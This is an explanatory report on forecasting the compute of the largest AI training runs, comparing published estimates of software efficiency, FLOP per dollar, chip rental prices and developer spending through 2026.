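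### Why the estimates disagree

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), one of the most recent attempts, combines several earlier figures to estimate that software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, an instantaneous rate of 0.92. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models, because he wants to know how much research a fixed stock of chips could do. He gives the rest to three training estimates, one of them for image recognition. His result is therefore not a direct estimate for the largest training run.

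| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Cautious assumption for forecasting | 1.3× | 0.12 | Not a statistical estimate |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1× | 0.32 | 1.8–2.6×, from the test of the powers alone |
| Tadepalli | Mixture of running and training | 2.5× | 0.40 | 1.5–7.5× |
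| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 0.45 | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier capability across benchmarks | 6× | 0.78 | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 1.0 | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capability | 16–60× | 1.2–1.8 | 2–200× around an overall view of 20× |

Much of the spread comes from the difference between catching up and advancing the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model can already do. Frontier progress is the improvement that better software brings to the most capable model. Catching up is easier because followers know the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, a more than thirtyfold reduction.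 But this depended on someone having already trained BERT, and it does not give the leader a way to train a better model with the same budget.

Each rate suits a different question. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year when it discusses how soon people could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, where catch-up progress is the relevant rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6-fold estimate when it describes the growth of the largest runs, and recommends checking for newer figures.

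The estimates also differ in how much of training they cover. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, while benchmark scores include its benefits. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the improvement from the first reasoning models matched that from about ten times as much training compute on some benchmarks. A gain that large raises the rate of software improvement for a year or two, but nobody can count on one every year. If a compute estimate includes only pretraining, the gains from FLOP used in post-training will also look like better software.

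Better data causes a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency grew 10 times a year, it would have grown about a million times between the two models, and it is hard to believe that changes in design alone account for that. Epoch AI suspects that much of the difference came from training text that was cleaner, better chosen or synthetic, meaning written by other models. Data improvements belong in software efficiency because they reduce the FLOP needed for a given result. But if a large model writes the text for a smaller one, leaving out the large model's compute overstates the saving.

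Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, lists three sources that put the halving time between 6 and 8 months. One is the 2024 study of pretraining, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third measures the cost of running models.

Davidson's doubling time of 2.5 years is far slower than any of these. Like Cotra, he lowered his figure partly because models may improve faster on benchmarks than on real work. The concern is reasonable, but it would reduce growth from 3 times a year to Davidson's 1.3 only if benchmarks overstated the orders of magnitude of progress by a factor of four. Epoch AI's author thinks that models generalise well enough to justify only a small discount. A doubling time of 2.5 years now looks much too slow as a forecast of software progress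 while training runs are growing quickly. It is more plausible if they have stopped growing, since it is close to the 1.4 times a year that the "Secret Sauce" figures imply for improvements shared by all developers.

### Choosing a rate

A forecast of the largest training run should use an estimate of frontier software progress that covers several years, counts data and post-training, and comes from runs about as large as the one being forecast. No published estimate meets all of those conditions. As long as physical compute keeps growing at about 4x a year, a central rate of 3x to 6x a year for software efficiency is defensible, and the forecast should also show the results for 2x and 10x.

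If a forecast assumes that growth in physical compute will slow, software progress is worth calculating twice, once assuming that software gains don't depend on scale and once assuming that they depend on it entirely. For example, if software efficiency and physical compute both grow by a factor of 4 a year, or 0.6 OOMs, and growth in physical compute then halves to 0.3 OOMs a year, software gains stay at 0.6 OOMs a year under the first assumption and fall to 0.3, or a factor of 2 a year, under the second. After five years, the two results differ by 1.5 OOMs, about a factor of 32, so a forecast that gives only one of them leaves out a large part of its uncertainty.

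A rate is probably a bad choice if it changes a lot when one model is dropped or comes from a few models released within months of each other. Rates based on prices need particular care. Scher found that the price per output token at a fixed benchmark score was falling about 82-fold a year. Another team adjusted for output length, competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, and got about 3-fold. Using the first figure as software efficiency would count cheaper chips twice, because FLOP per dollar already includes them, and would count lower profit margins as better algorithms.

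## Estimating FLOP per dollar

An estimate of how many FLOP a dollar buys depends on the forecaster's choices as well as the chip's price and speed. The forecaster has to choose whether to use the cost of buying or renting, whether to count the chip alone or the whole data centre, and whether to use peak speed or the speed a training run achieves. The estimate also depends on the number format and on how many years the owner spreads the purchase price over. Reasonable choices can give estimates for the same H100 that differ by more than a factor of three.

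### From a price tag to FLOP per dollar

The H100 in *GATE*, at $30,000 and a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar of its price. If the chip works for four years at 40% utilisation, each dollar buys

10¹⁸ × 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

before the owner has paid for a building, networking or power.

A chip that works for two years would give 0.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and one that works for six years would give 2.4 × 10¹⁸. *GATE* assumes that 30% of chips fail each year, so a chip works for about 3.3 years on average. The 30% comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 GPUs (the same type of chip as the H100) lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so the failure rate may be too high for modern chips.

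Accountants often assume that a GPU lasts six years. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from a firm that sells chip price data, argues that old GPUs stay useful for longer than the usual write-off assumes, because freely downloadable models run cheaply on them. Rents in autumn 2026 seem to support this. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9% to 143% higher than a steady six-year write-off would imply. But a shortage of new chips would also raise the rent on old ones, so this is weak evidence about how long a chip will cover its costs in normal conditions. The assumed lifetime affects the level of FLOP per dollar but not its growth, provided the forecaster uses the same lifetime throughout.

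### What a rented chip costs

In mid-October 2026, the average H100 rental price was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). An H100 can perform up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of the figure for the bare chip.

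Four years of rent at that price would cost $96,000. The $66,000 above the chip's purchase price pays for the rest of the server, the building, electricity, staff, hours when nobody rents the chip, and the rental company's profit. A developer that owns its data centres avoids paying that profit but still has the other costs, so its FLOP per dollar probably lies between the estimates based on the purchase price and the rental price.

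An hour on an H100 cost between $2.20 and $12.29 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that rents out GPUs. For a large training run, contract prices are a better guide than posted prices. Most rentals last six months or more at privately negotiated prices, and posted prices often change only after contract prices do, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

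The rental price of the same chip also changes over time. The price table in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a one-year H100 contract at $2.70–3.40 an hour in early 2023, $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 and $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. Using the midpoints of these ranges, FLOP per rental dollar rose by about 80% between early 2023 and October 2025, then fell by about 30% by April 2026.

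FLOP per dollar also depends on who is buying. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought about two and a half times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. Much of that gap comes from profit margins, because Google pays its suppliers' price for chips it designs itself, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Strong competition could therefore produce a large one-time rise in FLOP per dollar without any technical progress.

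Chinese developers can pay much more for the same hardware. A smuggled server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $3 million in China in late 2026, while a comparable server cost $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post.

### Number formats

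Numbers with more bits are more precise but take more memory and more circuitry to process. Epoch AI, which has data on more than 180 chips, notes that AI developers have moved to number formats with fewer bits over time. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed of a chip that supports the smaller format, so a FLOP/s figure means little without the format.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed with 32-bit numbers. This keeps the series consistent but misses most of the improvement in recent chips. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 performs 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, only 19% more than the previous generation's H200. Nvidia has focused on improving tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply blocks of lower-precision numbers, and developers use these circuits to train models.

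Comparing chips in their fastest formats makes the opposite mistake, because it counts a change of format as better hardware. Epoch AI's newest measure avoids this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits and 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits gets the same score in both formats.

Essentially none of the measured growth comes from the move to fewer bits, except where a chip's low-precision circuits are disproportionately fast. The gain from changing formats comes on top of that growth. If a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training over three years, a trend of 49% a year becomes 88% a year for those three years. It then returns to 49% unless the developer can halve the bits again. Going from 16 bits to one takes only four halvings, and training may work poorly long before that. Projecting 88% growth for a decade assumes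 more than three halvings, which would leave developers training with numbers of fewer than two bits.

### The measured trend

Epoch AI's latest estimate covers 24 AI chips sold from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, so chips that sold more count for more. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, it grew by 45% a year. A forecast that states spending in unadjusted dollars should use that figure.

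By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by the seconds in a year gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar at 16 bits, nearly three times the H100 figure in *GATE*. Both figures assume peak speed and include only the price of the chip.

The record covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100. A series that starts early in one generation and ends with the next in full production could easily overstate the long-run rate.

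A longer comparison suggests that this estimate doesn't overstate the trend by much. Epoch AI finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years. But part of that gain came from the introduction of tensor cores, which the P100 lacked, and that step can't be repeated. An earlier Epoch AI study found longer doubling times of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.46 years for all GPUs.

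| Source | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 54× |
| Epoch AI, earlier study, machine-learning GPUs | 2.1 years | 0.15 | 28× |
| Epoch AI, earlier study, all GPUs | 2.5 years | 0.12 | 17× |
| Bio Anchors | 2.5 years | 0.12 | 16× |
| *GATE*, starting rate | 2.5 years | 0.12 | 16× |
| Davidson, starting rate | 3 years | 0.10 | 10× |

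Davidson's rate rises later, so his ten-year gain would be larger than the table shows. A 3-year doubling time looks too slow for recent years. About 2 years is a reasonable central choice, with 1.7 and 3 years as alternatives.

The choice matters fairly little, because the fastest and slowest rows differ by only 0.7 OOMs after ten years. If software efficiency grows 10x a year rather than 2x, that produces the same gap in one year.

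### Why the industry's price can rise while chips improve

A laboratory that buys a hundred chips pays the going rate. If every large company tries to double its stock at once, the factories cannot keep up and the going rate rises. *GATE* represents this with an adjustment cost. Let r be the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a the timescale over which the industry can expand comfortably, and χ an exponent that sets how steeply costs rise. Then

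average cost ÷ list price = ((1 + a × r)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × r)

The defaults are 2 years for the timescale a and 4 for χ. The value of a comes from a study of 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020. The plants took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region.

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost ÷ list price | Cost of the last unit ÷ list price |
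|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |

These costs look too high to fit recent history. Since 30% of the stock wears out each year, the model's planner pays 2.3 times the list price just to keep the stock constant. Epoch AI's sales table implies that the chips sold in 2025 had about two and a half times the combined performance of all those sold in 2023 and 2024, so additions in 2025 were roughly 100% of the year's average stock. At that rate, the formula makes compute ten times as expensive as the list price, but buyers in 2025 got 91% more performance per dollar than in 2024. One likely reason is that manufacturers could switch factory capacity from other products to AI chips. As AI takes up more of that capacity, the formula may become more realistic.

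The parameter table in *GATE* describes an example with an exponent of 2, a timescale of one year and yearly spending equal to the value of the stock. It puts the share lost to adjustment costs at about 70%, but the equation gives 27%. Anyone who changes these settings should rely on the equation rather than the table's description.

The price rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that first-quarter contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some data centre operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. Factory capacity for the most advanced chips was also short. By March, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September.

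New chips also need a building and a power supply, and until those are ready, buyers keep renting old chips. SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines and data centre space among the things that AI demand has made more expensive. Analysts at S&P Global Energy estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers they expect manufacturers to ship.

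According to Andreessen Horowitz, rents rose between January and the autumn by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. A dollar of B200 rental therefore bought less than half as much computing in the autumn as in January, even though Nvidia shipped a better generation of chips that year. Yet Observer reports that the price of tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's output, fell by nearly 60% between May and November, so token prices are a poor guide to hardware costs.

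Davidson wrote in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, but that he had not analysed by how much. His rental example was an A100 that cost $1 an hour and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which gives 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The October 2026 figure for the H100 is only about 50% higher. Both figures are rough, but FLOP per dollar would have more than tripled in three years if it had doubled every 1.7 years.

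The shortage showed signs of easing by late November. Freedom Bunker reports that renting a B300 in America cost $7.19 an hour, down from $7.72 in October, and that new export rules had led operators in South-East Asia to sell chips they had already installed. If chip plants take about two years to build, the shortage could last well into 2028, though it could end sooner if demand weakens. A forecaster can treat the shortage as a temporary change in the level of FLOP per dollar. Even a permanent doubling of prices would lower FLOP per dollar by 0.3 OOMs, equal to about two years of hardware progress.

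### Physical limits

*GATE* caps hardware efficiency at 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar, five OOMs above its starting value. The calculation starts from an estimate that chips based on today's transistor technology could perform at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. If electricity fell to one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the assumed current price, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over a ten-year life, that is 10²³ FLOP a year.

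The energy estimate is for 4-bit numbers, but the H100's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers. With the 16-bit estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, the same steps give a ceiling of about 10²², only four OOMs above the starting value. Both ceilings fall within the model's range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

Progress slows well before hardware reaches the ceiling. The model multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the original distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in OOMs, so growth halves once hardware has covered two and a half of the five OOMs. The slowdown makes little difference over ten years. If the underlying rate stayed at 27.5%, FLOP per dollar would rise about 11-fold, compared with 16-fold without the slowdown. With the lower ceiling, it would still rise almost 11-fold.

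A second limit, set by heat, applies to the total amount of computing, whatever its price. If all the world's chips reached the best possible energy efficiency and used 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year, they could perform about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. As the stock of computing capacity approaches that figure, a growing share becomes unusable, reaching half when the stock equals it. Reaching the limit would take nearly seven quadrillion H100s.

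## Estimating spending on the largest training run

Leading AI developers rarely disclose what a training run cost, so most published figures are outside estimates. An analyst works out how many FLOP or hours of chip time the run took, then multiplies that by a price per unit.

### From chips or text to FLOP

An estimator who knows the hardware can apply the earlier formula for physical compute, with chip-hours in place of the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, its 2025 flagship, based on known details of Grok-3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the chips would have performed 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, or 3.5 × 10²⁶ at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies 57% utilisation, a high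 figure for a run of this size. Doing part of the training with 8-bit numbers could explain it, and so could an error in either estimate.

The other method estimates training compute in FLOP as about 6 × parameters × tokens (pieces of text). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Developers of closed models now usually keep both numbers secret, so estimates for those models usually have to use the hardware method.

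To convert FLOP into dollars, Epoch AI uses this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The $490 million estimate for Grok 4 implies a price of $2 per H100-hour. An estimate that assumes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 40% utilisation would give 351 million H100-hours and a cost of $700 million at the same price. Differences of this size are normal and amount to only 0.15 OOMs.

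### What counts as the cost

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compare several definitions of cost. They prefer the one that counts electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run. They estimate that hardware loses 28% of its value a year (0.14 OOMs) because better chips come out.

For example, they multiply the price of a chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, so a $30,000 H100 costs about $60,500 installed. Its value falls continuously at a rate of 32% a year, which is $2.22 an hour when the chip is new and $1.61 an hour when it is a year old. Over the 246 million chip-hours used to train Grok 4, this comes to $550 million if the chips were new and $400 million if they were a year old, before electricity. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million is therefore plausible.

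Training costs based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as costs that counted only electricity and the share of the hardware's value used up by the run. The purchase price of the hardware was higher still. GPT-4's chips, servers and network cost $800 million to buy, but the run used up $40 million, including electricity.

Salaries and company shares for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. These costs don't belong in the effective compute equation because they don't pay for FLOP.

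### Growth since 2016

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of leading training runs grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Their sample was 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate, raises the rate to about 3x. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

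Public estimates of the largest training cost have since grown more slowly than that trend. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. At 2.4x a year, it would have cost 18 times as much. Grok 4's estimated cost is already about ten times GPT-4's, so the data probably contained no more expensive run a year after Grok 4's release.

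Grok 4 was the largest training run with a published estimate in September 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There still seems to be no estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, quite possibly because of secrecy, so Grok 4's figure is best treated as a minimum for the largest run to date. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. If that trend held after Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

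Other studies track the purchase price of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the cost of the leading machines roughly doubled each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the cost of the cluster used in the largest run grows about 3x a year.

| Source | What grew | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Cost of the run | 2.4× | 0.38 |
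| Cottier and colleagues, without Google's chips | Cost of the run | 3.0× | 0.47 |
| Poleg, since GPT-4 | Cost of the most expensive run | 2.0× | 0.30 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Purchase price of the hardware | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Purchase price of leading machines | 2× | 0.30 |
| Epoch AI | Purchase price of the largest run's cluster | 3× | 0.48 |

These rates don't fit neatly with the 5x growth in FLOP. If FLOP per dollar grew 1.49x a year, spending would have had to grow 3.4x, which is faster than any row in the table. The periods and samples differ, and the hardware trend leaves out the extra FLOP developers gained by moving to shorter number formats. A forecaster who takes 2.4x for spending and 1.49x for hardware is therefore forecasting 3.6x growth in physical compute, which may be right but is slower than the 5x trend.

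### From the world's spending to one run

An estimate can also start from the money available. The cost of the largest run is

world spending on AI compute × the leading developer's share × the share of its compute that goes to final training runs × the largest run's share of those

A final training run produces the model a developer releases. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers.

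Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, and estimates that most of the world's AI compute goes to organisations other than the frontier developers. According to its data, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter and was growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore soon overtake OpenAI as the largest spender.

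There is much less evidence about how a developer divides its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to final training runs. The $5 billion is partly a guess. Press reports gave $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI doubles the second figure in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), assuming that OpenAI spreads the cost over two years. If OpenAI spread it over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share for final runs about 7%.

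OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2025 was $9 billion, a little over half of a total budget of about $17 billion. Applying the same proportions to 2026 gives the following estimate, whose last step is an assumption.

| Step | Share of the line above | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| World AI capital spending | | $1,000 billion |
| OpenAI's compute | 5% | $50 billion |
| Research and development | 54% | $27 billion |
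| Final training runs | 10% | $2.7 billion |
| Largest run | 50% | $1.35 billion |

The first line covers chips and buildings that last for years, while the others are running costs for one year, so the 5% is only a rough share of the world's compute. The other shares are uncertain too. If final runs take between 5% and 20% of research compute, and the largest takes between 30% and 70% of that, the estimate ranges from $0.4 billion to $3.8 billion.

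$1.35 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the $2.74 rental price and 40% utilisation, or about 1.4 × 10²⁷ at the FLOP per dollar implied by Epoch AI's two Grok 4 estimates. Both are below the 2.5 × 10²⁷ that growth of 5x a year would have produced by mid-2026. Either developers now put a larger share of their compute into final runs than OpenAI did in 2024, or the largest run has fallen behind the trend.

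Forecasters have often assumed much larger shares. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to training released models. They also calculate the largest model's share of each year's known training compute, which was 46% in 2020 (GPT-3) and 15% in 2022 (Google's Minerva). Even at 15% of that 40%, the largest run would use 6% of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI's whole share in the table. Their historical shares cover only models in a public database, so the total omits compute used for experiments.

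Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but OpenAI's 2024 figure is about 10 times. Some of the difference comes from method, because the older estimate was calculated from individual models such as GPT-3 and the newer one from a whole company's research budget. Experiments probably also take a larger share than they used to. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data and 20% for training runs. The share for training runs would be about four times what OpenAI's final runs get in the table.

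### How far the largest run's share can rise

In the simple model described earlier, Davidson assumes that world spending on compute doubles about every three years after "wake up", and that the largest run's share triples each year until it reaches a limit.

The *Takeoff speeds report* bases its estimate of growth in world spending on the growth of the chipmaker TSMC's revenue (14% to 29% a year), the growth of munitions production in the Second World War (20% to 45%) and the time needed to build a chip plant. Davidson settled on 22% and wrote that he would be surprised by anything above 40%.

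Actual growth has been faster. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In Davidson's units, that is 57% a year, or a doubling every 15 months. Not all of this money buys AI chips, but chip data also suggest that spending is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If performance per dollar rose by 49%, spending accounts for the remaining 1.7-fold increase.

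Davidson's 22% annual growth rate could still be right later. He noted that the AI chip market was already growing at about 30%, but dismissed this as evidence because AI chips were probably displacing other products in existing factories. Once there is little left to displace, growth depends on how fast the industry can build new plants. If world AI spending grew from $1 trillion at 57% a year, it would reach 10% of today's world output in about four years, compared with more than ten years at 22%.

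Davidson caps world spending on compute at 10% of world output. He reasons that about 60% of output now goes to wages, and that AI doing similar work might earn a smaller but still very large share. If one run uses at most 10% of the world's compute, spending on the largest run can reach 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion. Bio Anchors capped it at 0.25%. The *Takeoff speeds report* also gives a figure of 30% for world spending on compute, which would raise the limit for one run to 3%, but this is probably left over from a draft. If spending grows 2.4x a year, it would take seven and a half years to go from $1.35 billion to $1 trillion, so the choice of limit doesn't affect forecasts for the next few years.

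The limit on the share of the world's chips that the largest run can use matters sooner. In 2022 Davidson estimated that the world's graphics chips could perform 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, or 2 × 10²⁹ with ordinary processors included. A run using a tenth of that compute would have been 3 to 4 orders of magnitude larger than the largest known run, which used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He expected this gap to shrink to 1 or 2 orders of magnitude by 2030, because spending on the largest run would rise faster than the supply of chips.

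In the table above, the largest run costs 0.14% of world AI capital spending, so that share could grow by just under 2 OOMs before reaching 10%. Chip shipments also suggest that spending on the largest run has plenty of room to grow. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4's run used about 28,000 H100-years, so those chips alone could do about 70 such runs in a year.

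One developer would struggle to use all of this room for growth. Epoch AI assumes that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the supply for a distributed run. But to reach Davidson's 10% of a year's compute, a company with 30% of the chips would have to stop its experiments and turn away its customers for four months. If it put only a tenth of its yearly compute into the run, the run would use 3% of the year's supply, and the room for growth would be 1.3 OOMs.

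There is little evidence so far that the largest run's share of the world's capacity is tripling each year. If the largest run grew 5x while the world's capacity grew 2.6x, its share rose 1.9-fold. If no run exceeded Grok 4's in the following year, the share fell by more than half. A reasonable central forecast is that spending on the largest run grows 2.4x a year until its share reaches 3% to 10%, and then grows only as fast as world spending. Sensible alternatives to 2.4x are 1.8x, roughly what a constant share would produce at 2026 rates, and 3x.

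Epoch AI forecast the purchase price of the cluster used for the largest training run in 2030. Its median is $200 billion. It forecasts $30 billion if AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, and $1 trillion if investors come to expect widespread automation soon. By Cottier and colleagues' method, a four-month run on new hardware uses up about 11% of the hardware's value, so runs on these clusters would cost about $21 billion, $3 billion and $107 billion respectively.

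### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each main version of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in what extra compute could achieve. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. In Epoch AI's illustration, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with older methods give the same performance as $20 million of pretraining and $2 million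 of post-training with the new methods. These amounts are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. In a footnote, Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time, because experiments on larger models take longer and the work needs specially designed training tasks. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

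OpenAI's projected research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. GPT-5 is therefore not evidence that OpenAI cut back on compute. GPT-5's training compute was not unusual either. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the compute used in the very largest runs was growing 5x a year.

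GPT-5's training run used fewer FLOP than GPT-4.5's but may have been larger in effective compute. When calculating effective compute, the FLOP and software efficiency figures have to come from the same model, or from trends fitted to the same group of models. Multiplying GPT-4.5's FLOP by GPT-5's software efficiency gives the effective compute of a run that nobody carried out.

Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Spending that started at $2 million would reach $20 million after four months, matching a $20 million pretraining run, and $200 million after eight. Once post-training costs as much as pretraining, tripling it roughly doubles the whole budget or more, so growth has to slow. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless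 developers ran short of good data and training tasks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

### Counting reinforcement learning

Most of this new post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Its FLOP belong in the total because they help produce the model's final parameters. Leaving them out made little difference when post-training took 1% of the compute. But xAI suggested in its launch presentation for Grok 4 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, counting only pretraining would miss about half the run's compute.

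The 6 × parameters × tokens rule doesn't work here. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If a developer generates four attempts for each one it learns from, every token it learns from takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per parameter, more than twice what the rule gives. Chips also tend to have lower utilisation when they generate text, so a dollar buys fewer FLOP. Hours of chip time are therefore a safer starting point for estimating the cost.

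Epoch AI points out that it is less clear what to include when a larger model writes training data for a smaller one. The most practical rule is to count the compute used to write the data but not the compute used to train the larger model, because the developer can use that model for many other purposes.

### Limits other than money

A developer with enough money may still be unable to use it all in one run. As a cluster grows, its chips spend more time moving data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP can't be done efficiently in three months. This limit is 40 times Grok 4's compute, and training compute growing 5x a year from mid-2025 would reach it in late 2027. A longer run would raise the limit. Power is also a constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculates that if its trends continued,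 a machine would eventually need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Companies might have to spread a single run across several sites.

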